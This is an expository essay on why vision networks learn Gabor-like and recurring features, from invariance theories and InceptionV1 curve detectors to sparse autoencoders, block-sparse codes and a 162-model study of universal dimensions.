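A classifier should usually give the same answer when an object moves within the image. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove that in certain networks this kind of invariance forces the weights to be Fourier components. Their theorem covers any finite group of symmetries. The simplest case is shifts along a ring of *d* pixels.

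Take a unit with complex weights whose output is the magnitude |**w** · **p**|. If the output never changes when the image shifts, the shifted filter must give the same magnitude as the original for every image. This is possible only if the two filters differ by a factor of magnitude 1. Each shift therefore multiplies the weights by the same factor, and after *d* shifts they must return to where they started. The only solutions are

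$$w_j=u\,e^{2\pi i k j/d}$$

for a whole number *k* and a constant *u*. With four pixels and *k* = 1, the weights are (1, *i*, −1, −*i*), and the squared output is

$$(p_1-p_3)^2+(p_2-p_4)^2$$

Shifting the pixels by one place just swaps the two terms. The real and imaginary parts of the filter are gratings a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the pairs of simple cells that Pollen and Ronner reported.

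The theorem explains why gratings might recur regardless of image statistics, but its assumptions exclude ordinary networks. It requires complex weights in the first layer and, for deep networks, filters that are perpendicular to each other. Marchetti and colleagues trained small networks on an objective that explicitly rewarded invariance, so their experiments don't test whether classification produces enough invariance.

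A more basic difficulty is that convolution can make a network invariant to shifts without restricting the filter's weights. If the network applies a filter at every position and adds up the rectified responses, the total stays the same when the image shifts, whatever the filter looks like (apart from effects at the image borders).

Marchetti and colleagues also state that their theory does not cover localised functions such as Gabors. An older paper, *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013), derives Gabor functions from the requirement that complex cells, which combine the responses of simple cells, be as invariant as possible to changes of both position and scale. This result identifies the best filters for that goal, but doesn't show that gradient descent on a classification loss would find them.

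### The missing account of orientation

The theories explain different properties, and none of them derives the full set of filters in AlexNet's first layer.

| Theory | Spatial frequency | Localisation | Orientation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian inputs (Ingrosso and Goldt; Lufkin and colleagues) | Only for filters that stay spread out | Yes | No | Not included |
| Pruning (Redman and colleagues) | No | Yes, for the surviving connections | No | Not explained |
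| AGOP (Beaglehole and colleagues, 2023) | Yes, given a trained predictor | No | For eigenvectors, not single filters | In the matrix, but not explained |
| Invariance (Marchetti and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, for gratings that fill the image | Not included |

The explanation is weakest for filters that are both localised and oriented. Lufkin and colleagues report that their model produces no selectivity for orientation or phase. This may be because their equation averages each weight with its neighbours, which favours neighbouring weights of the same sign and so makes a blob, whereas an edge filter needs positive and negative regions side by side. When they preprocessed the images with a centre-surround filter, the receptive fields did develop separate subregions, but they could not analyse this case mathematically. They also suggest that noise may be important, because it helps produce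 orientation selectivity in an efficient-coding model by Karklin and Simoncelli.

A classifier with a similar first stage does learn oriented filters. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 11 convolutional layers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They put a single 11 by 11 filter before the first ordinary layer to model the lateral geniculate nucleus. It became a round centre-surround filter that correlated 94 per cent with the standard mathematical model of such cells. Gabor functions approximated the 7 by 7 filters in the next layer. The experiment did not test the network without the extra filter, so it cannot show that the centre-surround stage caused the orientation. But because the oriented filters emerged on CIFAR-10, the dataset's low resolution alone cannot explain why Leutenegger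 found no Gabor-like filters in his smaller networks.

*IRIS* (2026) tracks orientation selectivity through the training of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer that learns to match images with captions. The early layers, which were the most selective, became so very early in training, while the later layers gradually lost their selectivity. If the same is true of classifiers, a theory of early training, like that of Lufkin and colleagues, covers the period when selectivity appears but must still explain why the weights line up along an edge.

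## What recurrence shows about interpretable features

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often cite first-layer filters as a reason to expect readable, recurring features in deeper layers too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the best-known version of this argument. After thousands of hours of examining individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, they proposed three claims, which they called speculative:

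- **Features.** Networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and people can understand them.
- **Circuits.** The weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

If all three are true, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others, and could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If only universality is false, they might still be able to understand individual networks, but would have to start again with each new model.

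In their argument for universality, Olah and colleagues take it as widely accepted that first layers trained on natural images learn Gabor filters. They then ask whether, once one accepts that later layers contain meaningful features, it would be surprising if those features recurred too. The argument assumes that deeper features are meaningful and does not derive this from the first layer.

Recurrence and readability are also separate properties. Energy profiles recur across networks, but a bank of illegible filters can have the same profile as a bank of Gabor functions. Conversely, one network could contain a clear detector for a company's logo that no other network has learned.

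### Interpretability as a testable claim

Olah and colleagues define a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words. Two tests make this definition more precise. A good description of a unit should predict its responses to new stimuli and account for how later layers use its output.

People can predict a first-layer filter's responses poorly from its picture, even when the picture is clear. The two-pixel filter (1, −0.6) looks like a plain comparison of neighbouring pixels, (1, −1), but the responses of the two filters correlated at only 0.68 in the earlier example.

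### Why the first layer is a special case

First-layer weights act directly on pixels, and they act linearly until rectification. Neither is true of deeper weights. Consider a second-layer unit that adds the rectified responses of a filter and its negative, a pair that InceptionV1 often contains:

$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|$$

With the small vertical filter from the beginning, this unit outputs 1.34 for a vertical edge, whichever side is darker. The gradient of its output with respect to the pixels is **w** in one case and −**w** in the other. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the average gradient is zero, and a picture of it would be blank. "Vertical edge, either side darker" is still a good description of the unit, but finding it requires experiments with stimuli.

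The reason for the recurrence may also change with depth. Training on random labels produces nearly the same first-layer energy profile as training on true ones, which suggests that the profile comes from image statistics and the training procedure rather than from what the photographs depict. That explanation probably doesn't apply to a dog-head detector, because random labels don't train a network to treat different dog heads alike. Evidence that deeper features are readable therefore has to come from studying those features directly.

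### Curve detectors

The most thoroughly tested deeper features are the curve detectors in *mixed3b*, a few layers after the first in InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each is tuned to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them partly because they lie between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt. The table lists their seven arguments.

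| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Optimise an image to excite the unit | The image contains curves |
| Find photographs that excite the unit | Strong responses to curves at the expected angle, moderate ones to imperfect curves |
| Draw artificial curves | Responses only near the expected angle, and no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotate the photographs | As one unit stops responding, the unit for the next angle starts |
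| Read the incoming weights | Earlier curve detectors excite the unit if their angle is similar and inhibit it if their angle is opposite |
| Read the outgoing weights | Units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the detectors as expected |
| Set all the weights by hand | The handmade units behave much like the originals |

The handmade units are especially good evidence because they would have failed if the researchers had missed an essential part of the mechanism. But the trained units have many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. The tests also cannot rule out that the trained units respond to a rare second kind of stimulus.

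Members of the same team later studied one of these detectors, which was active in 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the detector had responded to them. Strong responses nearly always came from curves, but weak responses were far more common, and most of the images that produced them did not seem to contain a curve. When the team weighted each case by response strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the detector's total activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and a closer look revealed faint curves in many of the images the researcher had labelled as unrelated.

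The same experiments showed behaviour that the label "curve detector" does not predict. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could change the response by several standard deviations. The detectors also responded to short lines at right angles to the curve, and the team had several possible explanations but did not clearly favour one. The label is accurate for strong responses but much less complete for weak ones.

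### A feature that nobody had predicted

Researchers expected curve detectors, so they might have been too ready to see them. A feature they had not expected, found in the layer before, *mixed3a*, is a better check. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons there that respond to a fine pattern on one side of their receptive field and a coarse pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background.

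No single first-layer filter can detect fine texture regardless of where its stripes fall. A filter's response to a matching grating is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the phase, so it averages to zero over all phases. After rectification the average is 1/π of the maximum response, or about 0.32, so a later layer can add up rectified responses to measure how much fine texture a region contains.

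The weights are consistent with this kind of construction. Most of the strong inputs to the detectors come from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Each detector combines these two groups in a different spatial arrangement, which determines its orientation. Tests with artificial patterns confirmed that the groups respond to spatial frequency and are mostly insensitive to orientation.

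The description also fits how the network uses these neurons. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the largest weights from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. They often respond similarly whichever side has the finer pattern, as expected if a change in texture is a sign of a boundary between objects.

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, they could also separate the incoming weights into a fine and a coarse component. This is better evidence of universality than a similar response alone because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a fur detector and a dog-body detector could respond to many of the same photographs and still be different features.

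The evidence still covers only a few networks and features. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal" and left open whether such low-level features are the exception or the rule.

### Curve detectors missing among the neurons

Some neurons have no single clear meaning, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

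They also found a clear car detector in one layer, and the next layer spreads its output over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this arrangement superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear together.

Under superposition, features are directions that do not line up with single neurons, so researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations **x** as a sum of a few learned directions:

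$$\mathbf x\approx\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$$

Here **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is a direction and *f*ᵢ is its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. This is essentially Olshausen and Field's model of image patches, applied to a network's activations.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. The known curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations, where no neuron responds strongly. In the part of *mixed3b* that contains most of these detectors, some autoencoder features closely match the known neurons, and others respond to drawn curves at the missing orientations.

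The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. Two of the resulting features each responded to one orientation, while a third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method. When she increased the sparsity penalty, that feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. She describes the work as a very early report, based on examples rather than a systematic survey.

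### One continuous orientation or many detectors

If curves can have any orientation, filling the gaps with more detectors may be the wrong goal. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons and the sparse-autoencoder features both break up a single continuous variable. Their method replaces individual directions with *blocks* of several directions and looks for a code that minimises

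$$\frac12\Big\|\mathbf x-\sum_g \mathbf z_g D_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\,\times(\text{number of active blocks})$$

*D*_g contains the directions in block *g*, and **z**_g contains their coefficients. The penalty depends only on whether a block is active, so the coefficients inside an active block can vary freely. The overall size of **z**_g shows how strongly a feature is present, and the individual coefficients show which version it is.

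For example, suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the two activations (cos θ, sin θ), which lie on a circle. A code that uses one of *n* evenly spaced directions at a time can only approximate most angles, but one block with two directions can represent them all exactly.

| Code | Average error, share of squared length |
|---|---|
| 4 directions, one active | 18% |
| 8 directions, one active | 5.0% |
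| 16 directions, one active | 1.3% |
| 1 block of two directions | 0 |

More directions always reduce the error, so the data never reveal a correct number of curve detectors.

In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found one block that stays active for curves at every orientation. They allowed it 16 dimensions and measured how its contribution changed as a drawn curve turned through a full circle. Three wave-like components, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn, accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second component does not change when a curve turns by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the curve neurons that respond to two opposite orientations read from it.

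These components are weaker evidence for a single variable than they seem. If separate curve detectors have identical bell-shaped responses and are evenly spaced around the circle, the covariance of any two depends only on the angle between them. Their principal components are therefore waves in θ, for the same reason that the principal components of photographs are gratings. Smooth responses also put most of the variance into the slowest waves. A population of separate detectors and a single circular variable can therefore describe the same activity.

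Choosing between the descriptions requires knowing how later layers use the activity. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis up to that point as purely statistical. They also intervened in a different network, the image generator SDXL, where changing the coefficients inside a block for pretzels produced different versions of a pretzel. A more direct test for InceptionV1 would be to change the coefficients inside the curve block in a similar way and measure how the circle and spiral detectors respond.

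### The same question for a bank of Gabor filters

A bank of Gabor filters raises the same question, because each filter's phase is a point on a continuous scale. For a fixed position, orientation and frequency, the formula for the cosine of a sum gives

$$\mathbf w_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;\mathbf w_{\text{even}}-\sin\varphi\;\mathbf w_{\text{odd}}$$

where the even filter has phase 0 and the odd filter has phase −π/2. All the phases lie in one plane, so two filters determine the responses of every other filter in it. An edge detector and a line detector at the same place can count as two features, or as two samples of one oriented pattern with a variable phase. Orientation works the same way for first derivatives of a Gaussian, but Gabor functions with many stripes need more than two filters to cover all orientations.

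In vision science, the energy model of complex cells treats such a pair as a unit. It adds the squared responses of the two filters, *s*²_even + *s*²_odd, which measures the strength of the pattern almost regardless of its phase. Fel and colleagues compare their blocks to these cells, although the blocks keep the phase that complex cells discard.

If their filters have different phases, two networks can cover the same plane without sharing a filter, like the vertical–horizontal and diagonal pairs from the beginning. This could explain some of the poor matches between single filters in different networks.

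Brown and colleagues found that retraining the later layers cannot undo an arbitrary rotation, so individual Gabor filters are still real parts of each network's computation. However, their exact phases and number may differ between networks.

### Whether sparsity finds parts or imposes them

The sparsity penalty used to train sparse autoencoders could make them list separate features even when the activations have no separate parts. This concern does not apply to AlexNet's first-layer filters, which were learned without a sparsity penalty on their units.

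Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images showed that their penalty does not impose Gabor shapes. But all those images were sums of sparse, separate components, so the tests could not show what happens when a component is continuous.

Fel and colleagues ran such a test on artificial activations, which they made by adding together points from known shapes, including circles, spheres and single directions. They then checked how much of each shape's variance one recovered feature or block could reproduce. The block methods reached 93 to 97 per cent, close to the 99 per cent possible with knowledge of the true structure. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached about 53 per cent because it split the curved shapes into fragments, imposing parts that the data did not have. However, the artificial data exactly matched the block methods' assumptions, so the test cannot show that real activations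 contain circles.

For real activations, they compared how many bits each code needs. Take 4,096 blocks of three directions with 8 blocks active, and compare this with 24 active directions chosen freely from the same 12,288:

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{8}\approx81\text{ bits},\qquad \log_2\binom{12288}{24}\approx247\text{ bits}$$

Both codes also include 24 coefficients, but the block code needs far fewer bits to specify which are active. On activations from DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels, the total description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions. When the researchers allowed up to 16 directions per block, the blocks effectively used about three on average. This result supports using blocks, but the block structure is itself an assumption, and Fel and colleagues expect other kinds of data, such as language and video, to need different structures.

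Another check is to train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose did in 2025 with activations from language models. In one large autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred across runs. A larger share recurred in autoencoders that penalised how strongly features activated than in those that kept a fixed number of features active.

Continuous variables are one possible reason for such disagreement. In the circle example, turning all eight directions by 22.5 degrees leaves the average error unchanged. Two runs could therefore learn equally good sets that share no directions, while a block would recover the same plane in both runs. Other causes are possible, such as too few directions for all the features in the data.

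Agreement between runs would not prove that the parts a method finds are real, because the method's own assumptions can produce the same misleading result every time. For example, principal component analysis returns nearly the same leading gratings from every large collection of photographs, but photographs are not made of gratings that fill the patch. Features from a sparse autoencoder therefore need the same tests as curve detectors, including tests of how later layers use them.

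### Universal dimensions in 162 vision models

Most studies of universality in deeper layers compare a handful of networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162, including convolutional networks and transformers trained with and without labels. The study ran the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through every model and recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer.

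Different models have different units, so the researchers compared similarities between images. For each model, they computed a matrix *S* with one entry per pair of photographs, close to 1 if the model represents the two in nearly the same way and close to 0 if it represents them very differently. They then approximated it as

$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge0$$

where *W* has 50 columns. Each column, which they call a dimension, assigns every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might have high scores for animals, another for red things. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its one-to-one partners in the other 161 models.

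Unrelated dimensions whose scores are never negative overlap by chance. If two such dimensions each give the same positive score to a random half of the photographs and zero to the rest, their squared cosine is about 0.25. If each gives a positive score to only 5 per cent, it is about 0.0025. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the photographs and measuring the overlap that remained.

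After the correction, universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54. The median agreement between repeated analyses of the same model was 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of what one could expect from identical models. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero. The universality ranking stayed roughly the same when the researchers used a different set of photographs (a rank correlation of 0.81), left out whole families of models (0.83) or kept only a fifth of the models (0.97).

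To measure interpretability, the researchers showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. They found a shared meaning in 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, whether or not the photographs also looked alike. This is direct evidence that recurrence and interpretability are correlated in deep layers, although they are separate properties in principle.

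Some of the relationship could still come from noise in the analysis. A dimension that the factorisation recovered badly would be unlikely to have a match in another model and hard for people to describe. The test of interpretability is also weaker than the tests of curve detectors, because agreeing on what 64 photographs have in common doesn't predict responses to new images or explain how the network uses the dimension. A dimension is a grouping of photographs, not a unit or a circuit. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

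The causes of universality also seem different from those in the first layer. Among 23 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, the type of task had a large effect on universality, and networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. All 23 scored low compared with the full set. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

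Mahner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, since architecture, model size and the amount of training data had no significant effect. Some of these comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. For example, in a comparison of nine transformers trained with and without captions, the estimated effect of captions was fairly large but not statistically significant. The models also share a bias towards tasks that people find useful, and the photographs show everyday objects, so human categories may recur partly because people chose the tasks and the photographs.

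Universal dimensions predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of macaque cortex better than model-specific ones did. They also better predicted which of three photographs people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of people's choices and the less universal half predicted 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

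But universal dimensions were no more important to the models than model-specific ones. Removing a dimension of either kind from a model's similarity matrix did about the same damage on average. A catalogue limited to features that recur and that people can name would therefore leave out much of what distinguishes images inside any particular network.
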